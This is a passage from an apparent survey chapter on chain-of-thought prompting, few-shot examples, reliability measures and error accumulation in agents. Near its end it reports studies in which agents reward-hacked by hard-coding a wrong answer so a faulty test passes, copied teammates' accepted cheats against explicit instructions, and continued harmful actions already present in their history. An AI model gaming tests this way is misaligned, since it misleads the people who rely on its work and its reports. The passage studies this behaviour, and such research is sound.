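In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on harder questions outside mathematics. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to "Think step by step" and another told it to answer directly without explanation.

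The step-by-step instruction raised the average score by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. Responses took 20–80% longer. Gemini Flash 2.5 also became less consistent. The share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1%.

The instruction made more difference to models without built-in reasoning. It raised the average score of Gemini Flash 2.0 by 13.5% and of Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 11.7%. But the number of questions Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, so writing out its reasoning introduced mistakes on questions it would otherwise have got right. The gains are relative to a prompt that forbids any explanation. When Meincke and colleagues let the models respond freely, many wrote out some reasoning anyway, and for those the instruction added less.

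In other reports, the same group at the Wharton business school cautions against relying on standard prompting tricks. In one, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, the group tested six models on graduate-level questions and found no consistent benefit from telling them to act as experts. In another, described on Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* page, it found that small changes in prompting or scoring could greatly change the same model's results.

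Examples can also make reasoning models perform worse. Guo and colleagues wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, and recommended that users describe the problem and the desired output format instead. They gave no figures for this, so it is unclear how large the loss is or whether it applies to all tasks. OpenAI's guide for o1 and its successors advises developers to avoid step-by-step instructions and to try a prompt without examples first. Any examples they add should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies can worsen the results.

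These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Evidence about the strongest models of late 2026 comes mainly from their developers, who publish advice but few detailed results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends describing the desired outcome, the project's conventions and the decisions that need a person's input. Its sample prompts consist of instructions, with no worked examples, and a separate effort setting controls the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, warns that detailed procedures from old prompts can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical.

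OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI advises cutting repeated instructions, repeated examples and long tool descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having fewer examples.

Anthropic also finds that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a detailed plan written by a person. It recommends step-by-step prompts only as a fallback when thinking is off, and notes that some of its models might refuse to write out their reasoning in the response. It is more positive about examples than DeepSeek is, saying that a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency and that worked examples influence how Claude thinks about similar problems. The companies are describing different models, and probably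 different uses. On a mathematics test, usually only the right answer counts, whereas a business may also need the answer in a particular form.

### What examples still supply

Better reasoning can't tell a model about a convention that exists only inside one office. Suppose the invoice agent has to write a short note whenever it holds a payment:

```
Invoice 1988: billed for 20 chairs, received 18
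Note: QTY 18/20, supplier to credit

Invoice 1993: billed at 9 euros a lamp, ordered at 8
Note: PRICE 8/9, supplier to credit

Invoice 2041: billed for 40 boxes, received 36
Note:
```

A capable model will probably write "QTY 36/40, supplier to credit". Without examples, it could have worked out that four boxes were missing, but not that this office writes "QTY" or puts the correct figure before the billed one. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide similarly uses examples to show a model how to name variables in code and which labels to give product reviews. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* lists formatting, phrasing and scope among the things examples can regulate.

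In both notes, the correct figure is also the smaller one, so the model could just as well conclude that the smaller figure comes first. It would then get the order wrong if a supplier billed for 36 boxes after delivering 40. Anthropic recommends varied examples that include unusual cases for this reason, and Google Cloud recommends always combining examples with clear instructions. A one-sentence instruction to put the correct figure first would remove the ambiguity.

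Examples can also help with tasks that are unlike anything in training, such as the altered arithmetic that GPT-5, itself a reasoning model, inferred from solved problems. A stated rule can work better than examples, as it did for the largest Qwen2.5 model in the same tests. Examples are therefore most useful when the rule is hard to put into words, as with the tone of a company's letters or the line between a "late" and a "missing" bank transfer. If a model lacks a fact, such as a supplier's credit terms, putting that fact in the context is simpler than giving examples.

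A developer who inherits a long prompt may not know which of its examples still help. OpenAI suggests removing one group of examples or instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. It suggests keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness.

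## How reliable a single chain of thought is

A model that reasons well on average can still be wrong on the one invoice that matters. When people call a model reliable, they may mean any of four things:

| Kind of reliability | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | It decides correctly on, say, 90 of 100 invoices |
| Consistency | It decides correctly on the same invoice every time it runs |
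| Robustness | It still decides correctly if the supplier writes "cartons" instead of "boxes" |
| Success on unfamiliar problems | It decides correctly on a kind of invoice unlike anything in its training text |

Most published scores measure only average accuracy. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent. The probabilities of at least one success in $k$ tries, and of success on all $k$, are

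$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

A model with a 90% chance of being right on each independent try will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but it will be right on all eight only 43% of the time. A model that always gets the same 90 out of 100 invoices right and the other ten wrong also averages 90%, however many times it repeats the task. Most models fall somewhere between these two cases, and we can't tell where from the average alone.

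### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests consistency and robustness together. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

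The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five solved every family at least some of the time, so they had the necessary abilities but did not always apply them. In the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success was 80 percentage points.

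These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test also only partly measures reasoning, since a model can misread a picture and then reason correctly from the misreading. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

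### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether reasoning holds up when a school mathematics problem changes slightly. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers to make 50 versions. It then tested 25 models, using eight worked examples with chains of thought. Every version of a question took the same steps to solve, yet the accuracy of Gemma2-9B differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of versions. Changing the numbers affected the models more than changing the names. Most models also did better on the original questions, perhaps because those questions were in their training data.

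Another experiment added a detail to each problem that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% in the worst case. Including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the distracting detail, helped only some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" instead of reasoning logically.

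The evidence from changed numbers is weaker than it first looked. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a small difference can easily be luck. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for this uncertainty and for the similarity between versions of the same question. They found a significant change in accuracy in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, such as one that asked for a short Python program.

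Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant details, where the original finding has held up better. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared distracting details with neutral filler. When models wrote a chain of thought, filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and a detail that seemed relevant lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without digits made no measurable difference. The models therefore lost accuracy because they used information they should have ignored, not because the problems were longer.

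### The argument that chains imitate patterns

The conclusion about copied reasoning steps is hard to test on commercial models, because outsiders don't know what was in their training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate result before its answer.

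The models wrote the whole chain and answer correctly 100% of the time on combinations of operations from the training data. When models trained on three combinations were tested on a fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice, only 0.01% of outputs were fully correct. The intermediate steps were right, but the final answers were almost always wrong. In another test, the models had learned the operations in only one order and had to apply them in the other. They wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

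Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that chains of thought reproduce patterns from training and break down outside them. But a little extra fine-tuning was enough to repair the failures on new combinations, with only about 0.015% of the data coming from the new kind of problem.

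They also support their view with a theorem about the average error on new problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the training problems, $B$ is the largest possible error, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between the two sets of problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The term $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training set grows. The theorem guarantees that a model that does well in training will also do well on similar problems, but it doesn't imply that the model will fail on different ones. Once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5, the right side is at least $B$, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible error. The evidence for failure on unfamiliar problems therefore comes from the experiments.

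Those experiments have limited reach because a model trained on only two operations has had little chance to learn that operations can be combined freely. Models pretrained on ordinary text can sometimes do this, as when Gemma-2 combined addition with adding one in the off-by-one sums. Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights on their letter problems, which makes the result more general. But they acknowledge that nobody can properly measure $\Delta$ for a commercial model whose training data is secret. Without that measurement, it is too easy to judge whether a problem is familiar by whether the model solves it.

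### Puzzles, output limits and impossible problems

Puzzles let researchers make a task harder without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without long reasoning. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

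On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but as the puzzles got harder still, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at about eight disks, which takes at least 255 moves. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote shorter chains, although they were well short of their length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

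Performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that large versions of the river-crossing puzzle are rarer on the web, which would fit the view that models depend on familiar patterns.

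In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. With a boat for three people, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Long Hanoi solutions also exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks take roughly 328,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

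Lawsen ran only a few trials and admitted that output limits don't explain everything. Most models failed before nine disks, and the moves for eight take only about 2,600 tokens. He suggested that the models had cut their answers short unnecessarily.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly supports both sides. The researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of the puzzle was not the main difficulty. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, which kept each output short, but the model still failed at about eight disks.

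The Tower of Hanoi failures are real, but they don't show that the models lacked the method. Several models could write the method as a program but failed when they had to write out hundreds of moves themselves, because a single mistake ruins the solution.

### Open problems solved in 2026

All these puzzle experiments used models from 2025, and later results rule out the broadest claims about imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

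Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the models cannot have copied them from their training text. A chain of thought can therefore do more than replay a solution the model has seen. New proofs can still combine familiar techniques, and models may still do better the closer a problem is to what they know. That is a much less serious criticism, since human mathematicians also rely heavily on known techniques.

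These proofs are strong evidence that models can reason, but they show what models can do at their best. The same generation of models can prove famous conjectures and still miscount coffee mugs, because mathematical research needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failed attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a proof checker would find it. The invoice agent usually gets one attempt, and often nothing checks its decision.

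### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning for longer does not always make a model more reliable. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the candidate solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its chains of thought. For Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to four disks, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, so later candidates tended to be worse. With five to seven disks, later candidates were slightly better. With eight or more, nearly all candidates were wrong.

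Extra checking can improve accuracy on hard problems and reduce it on easy ones. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders its answer, it has a 2% chance of abandoning a right answer and a 30% chance of correcting a wrong one. After many checks, its accuracy approaches 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%, which is much better than a starting accuracy of 60% but worse than one of 99%. In practice, these probabilities differ between problems, so the best length for a chain does too.

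Hard problems lead to both longer chains and more mistakes, so finding more errors in long chains does not show that the length caused them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) measured how accuracy changes as models reason for longer. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. The researchers also designed five tasks to bring out failures, and on some of these, accuracy fell for some models as the reasoning grew longer. They counted a fall only if it was larger than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. A developer who tests a longer reasoning setting only on ordinary mathematics could therefore miss a drop in accuracy on other tasks.

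### What majority voting can repair

Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains, works well against random errors. The first row below gives the chance that more than half the chains are right if each independently has an 80% chance of being right. In the second row, each chain has only a 40% chance, and all the wrong chains give the same answer.

| Chance that one chain is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
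|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 40%, with one common wrong answer | 32% | 15% |

As the number of chains grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. This makes the model more consistent whether that answer is right or wrong, so on questions where it is wrong, the model becomes consistently wrong. Accuracy across a whole test can rise no further than the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

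The kiwi problem shows how such shared errors can arise. Two models from different companies made the same subtraction and reached the same wrong total, 185, so a vote between them would have returned it. One output from each model doesn't show how often they would repeat the mistake, but drawing more chains doesn't remove a misleading detail from the problem.

Results from newer models are mixed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested voting with five chains per problem on 100 GSM8K problems. GPT-5.2 improved from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. The fall could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The starting scores are also suspiciously low, given that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% on GSM8K in tests by Pushkin and colleagues. Some of the errors may have come from the limit of 1,024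 tokens per chain or from the program that extracted the answers. If so, part of GPT-5.2's gain may have come from correcting those errors rather than from better reasoning.

The invoice agent could run five times and hold any payment on which the runs disagree. This would catch an occasional misreading of the delivery record. If the record itself wrongly listed 40 boxes, all five runs would probably approve the payment. Only a check against another source, such as a count of the boxes in the storeroom, would reveal the mistake.

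## Examples, reasoning and accumulated error in agents

An agent may take dozens of actions on one task, choosing each based on a context that contains the developer's examples and the record of its earlier steps. A good example can therefore improve every step, but a bad step can also affect all the steps after it.

### What thoughts added to the first ReAct agents

A ReAct prompt contains a few complete trajectories in which the agent writes thoughts between its actions. To measure what the thoughts contribute, Yao and colleagues deleted them from the example trajectories and ran the same model again. They used PaLM and got these success rates in 2022:

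| Task | Without thoughts (%) | With thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (household text game), best prompt | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a description) | 30.1 | 40.0 |

Thoughts helped most in the two tasks that consist mainly of actions. An ALFWorld game can take more than 50 steps, and agents without thoughts tended to lose track of what they had already done. The score of 71% came from the best of six prompts. The average was 57%, and the worst prompt, at 48%, still beat the best one without thoughts. The kind of thought seemed to matter too, as the best score was 53% when the thoughts described only the current state and the remaining goal, without planning or guessing where an object might be.

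On HotpotQA, a plain chain of thought with no access to Wikipedia scored 29.4%, slightly better than ReAct. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with a plain chain of thought and none of ReAct's, but faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for the plain chain. In one frequent error, the agent kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The best method, which scored 35.1%, ran ReAct first and switched to a majority vote over chains of thought if the agent had no answer after seven steps.

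### Whether the thoughts cause the gain

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that reasoning explained these gains. They kept the ALFWorld game and rewrote the examples in the prompt, with these success rates in percent:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
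|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts with no information about the task | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions in place of guidance | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Both examples from a different task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three GPT models, so their performance did not depend on alternating thoughts with actions. Using thoughts without any useful content made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and raised GPT-4's score, but it cut Claude Opus's successes by almost half. GPT-4 and Claude Opus were tested on only 60 games per prompt, which gives each score a standard error of about 6 points. Claude's drop is too large to be explained by chance, so the content of the thoughts did matter for the strongest agent in the test.

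The last row shows a much larger effect. Every model failed almost completely when the examples demonstrated a different task, even though they came from the same simulated household and used most of the same actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% even when the tasks differed only slightly, with examples that showed how to put one object somewhere and a task that required putting two there. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating similar examples instead of reasoning. Another possible interpretation is that the examples led the models to recognise the wrong task. With six examples, one for each type of task in the game, three of the models scored close to their original results or slightly better, and the fourth could not fit the examples into its context window. But the researchers always put the matching example last, so this result does not show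 how the agents would do if nobody knew the task in advance.

These tests covered one game and models from 2024 or earlier. ALFWorld also requires little calculation at each step, so a model may often be able to choose the next action without writing anything. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that depends more on calculation. Models received a list of words, each with a number attached, and had to add up the numbers for certain words. DeepSeek-V3 could handle only a few words when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, could handle more than 100. Written reasoning thus makes a large difference when an action depends on a long calculation, even if it adds little to simple choices like those in ALFWorld.

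### Reusing successful trajectories

If examples need to resemble the task, an agent can build up its own supply. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used this procedure:

1. Start with a small database of trajectories that people have written.
2. Let the agent attempt a set of training tasks. Before each decision, a program retrieves the stored passages closest in meaning to the agent's goal, its plan and its latest thought or observation, and adds them to the prompt.
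3. If the agent completes the task, save its trajectory in the database.
4. If it fails, discard the trajectory, because it is hard to tell which of its steps were good.

The success rate rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. The gain on ALFWorld was larger than the gain from switching from GPT-4o mini to the larger GPT-4o.

Some successful trajectories included bad decisions, and they led to failures when the agent later used them as examples. Suppose the invoice agent once approved a payment without reading the delivery record, and all the goods happened to have arrived. The database would store this as a success, and the agent might copy the shortcut on a later delivery with four boxes missing.

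To find such trajectories, Sarukkai and colleagues gave each trajectory $\tau$ a score:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}.$$

Here $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the trajectory during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A trajectory that the agent retrieved three times in a successful task and once in a failed one scores 0.75. The score is only a rough guide, because a useful trajectory will score badly if the agent retrieves it mainly for hard tasks. The researchers also grew several databases in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best, since early differences between databases tended to grow. With such improvements, success on ALFWorld reached 93%.

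### Examples from other environments

Agents often work in unfamiliar environments, such as a new website, and must infer the layout from what they observe. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples from other environments help agents do this.

In the main experiment, each point on a grid is named after a fruit. The model receives a list of 48 to 80 fruits from a random walk between neighbouring points and can use it to infer a map. It then sees a few pairs of fruits, such as "lime" and "fig", where the second lies two steps to the right of the first, and has to complete a new pair. Each example in the prompt is a whole solved problem of this kind, with the fruits in different places. In nine models from seven families, accuracy rose with the number of examples.

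The examples made the model use the map more, but they did not improve the map. Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's hidden states which fruits were neighbours, and it did about as well with no examples as with 32. When they removed the map information from the hidden states, the probability of the right answer fell, and it fell further when the prompt contained examples. They compared this with removing unrelated information, to rule out the possibility that any damage would have had the same effect.

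They caution that greater use of the map explains only part of the improvement, because the models also learned shortcuts, such as ruling out some possible answers. Still, examples from other environments also improved the choice of actions on unfamiliar websites, legal moves in the board game Othello, and the share of correct cells in ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

These results fit with the failures in ALFWorld, where Verma and colleagues made agents fail by giving them examples of a different task in the same environment. Matsutani and colleagues' examples of the same task helped, even though they came from a different environment. Examples may therefore matter more for showing an agent what to do than for describing where to do it.

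### An agent's history as a set of examples

After a few steps, an agent's own record looks much like an example trajectory, because it has the same format of thoughts, actions and observations. The mechanisms that continue patterns from the developer's examples, such as induction heads, can also continue patterns from the agent's own steps. The loops in ReAct may arise this way, since each repetition adds another example of repeating, though Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding partly caused them. Usually nobody has checked the agent's recent steps, whereas a developer can check the examples in advance.

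Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of past errors directly. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes after 15 turns, so its accuracy must have been lower in later turns.

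Either the longer context or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen proportion of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a new total as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when the previous total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the proportion of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone was no longer a problem for them, but they still made more mistakes when the history contained errors. Under the Bayesian account of in-context learning, wrong answers are evidence that the text comes from someone who makes mistakes, so the model continues it with more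 mistakes.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

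Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, so the researchers also read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, resembled self-conditioning. These are estimates, and in a real task it is often unclear whether the first mistake led to the second or the same difficulty caused both.

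### Harmful actions in the history

Past actions can also be morally wrong. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already been taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chose from two safe actions and two unsafe ones, with its reasoning switched off where the provider allowed. Given a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose a safe action every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe one in 76% of the scenarios. That fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders, so the order accounted for part of the result. Other prompt wordings could make most of the models far more likely to continue acting harmfully.

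Examples can also affect behaviour that they do not demonstrate. Researchers have seen this in fine-tuning and call it "weird generalisation". For instance, a model fine-tuned on harmless facts about a historical figure may take on that person's character and answer unrelated ethical questions in that character. The forum post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can be enough to cause such a change, but they failed to do so with three of the original datasets, which concerned German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

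### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly read each other's work, so one agent's actions can become another's examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects reward hacking, which is exploiting the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

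Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna with a medium amount of reasoning. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round. A program had labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A teammate's example explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence but no code to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%). The teams had also produced their own records, so cheating may have been easier on the problems where a cheat was on file. A cleaner experiment used planted records. With one accepted cheat on file, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, compared with 44% without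 one. The rates with and without a cheat on file were 86% and 9% for gpt-4.1, and 58% and 17% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat gives an agent a working method and a sign that the system allows it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the record. When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore matters, but most agents used the method without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

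Agents also copied the cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, with 72 of 84 doing so, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence evidently came from the text in the context, since the weights never changed.

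In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, especially if they came early. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

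The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested were not affected by wrong sums in their history, but gpt-5.6-luna, which also reasons before acting, usually copied a cheat. This is probably because a cheat helps the agent pass the test, while an old wrong sum is no use for the next one. Reasoning may therefore keep an agent from repeating pointless errors but not from copying a bad method that works.

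### How small error rates accumulate

Even rare mistakes add up in a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, then it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues turned this around to find the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil.$$

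| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent manage about ten times as many steps. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem slower than it is.

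Both assumptions are too simple. Errors are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. The earlier distinction between average accuracy and consistency therefore also applies to the steps within a single task.

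Self-conditioning also makes mistakes dependent on one another, but it doesn't change the 37% chance of making none, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when mistakes can be corrected, since an agent that has made one is more likely to make another while trying to recover.

An agent can correct many of its mistakes. If the invoice agent misreads a delivery record, it can read the record again before it pays. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%, the same as for an agent with 99.9% accuracy that never corrects itself.

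### How well agents recover

How often real agents correct their errors is less certain, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Uninformative search results caused 23% of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, and Yao and colleagues found that the agent had difficulty recovering from them. This may be partly because it was prompted only with successful human trajectories. Xu explains that when an agent learns by copying experts, a small deviation can take it into a situation that no expert's example covers. One remedy is to collect corrections for the situations the agent itself gets into. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, examples that included failed actions raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 50% but did not help Claude Opus. They measured only whether agents finished their tasks, not how many errors the agents corrected.

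Telling a model to check its work does not always stop errors from accumulating. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total in each turn before adding the next number. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

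Removing old turns from the context worked better for models without thinking. The fewer recent turns the harness kept, the longer the models continued accurately. But the running-total task suits this method because each turn requires only the latest total and the list of numbers. The invoice agent needs the price from its first step to calculate the overcharge in its last, so a harness that kept only the latest steps would remove the price along with an old error.

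## What faithful reasoning means and how it is tested

The invoice agent wrote that it was holding invoice 2041 because four boxes were missing. That may have been its reason, or it might hold every invoice from that supplier and write whatever justification fits.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

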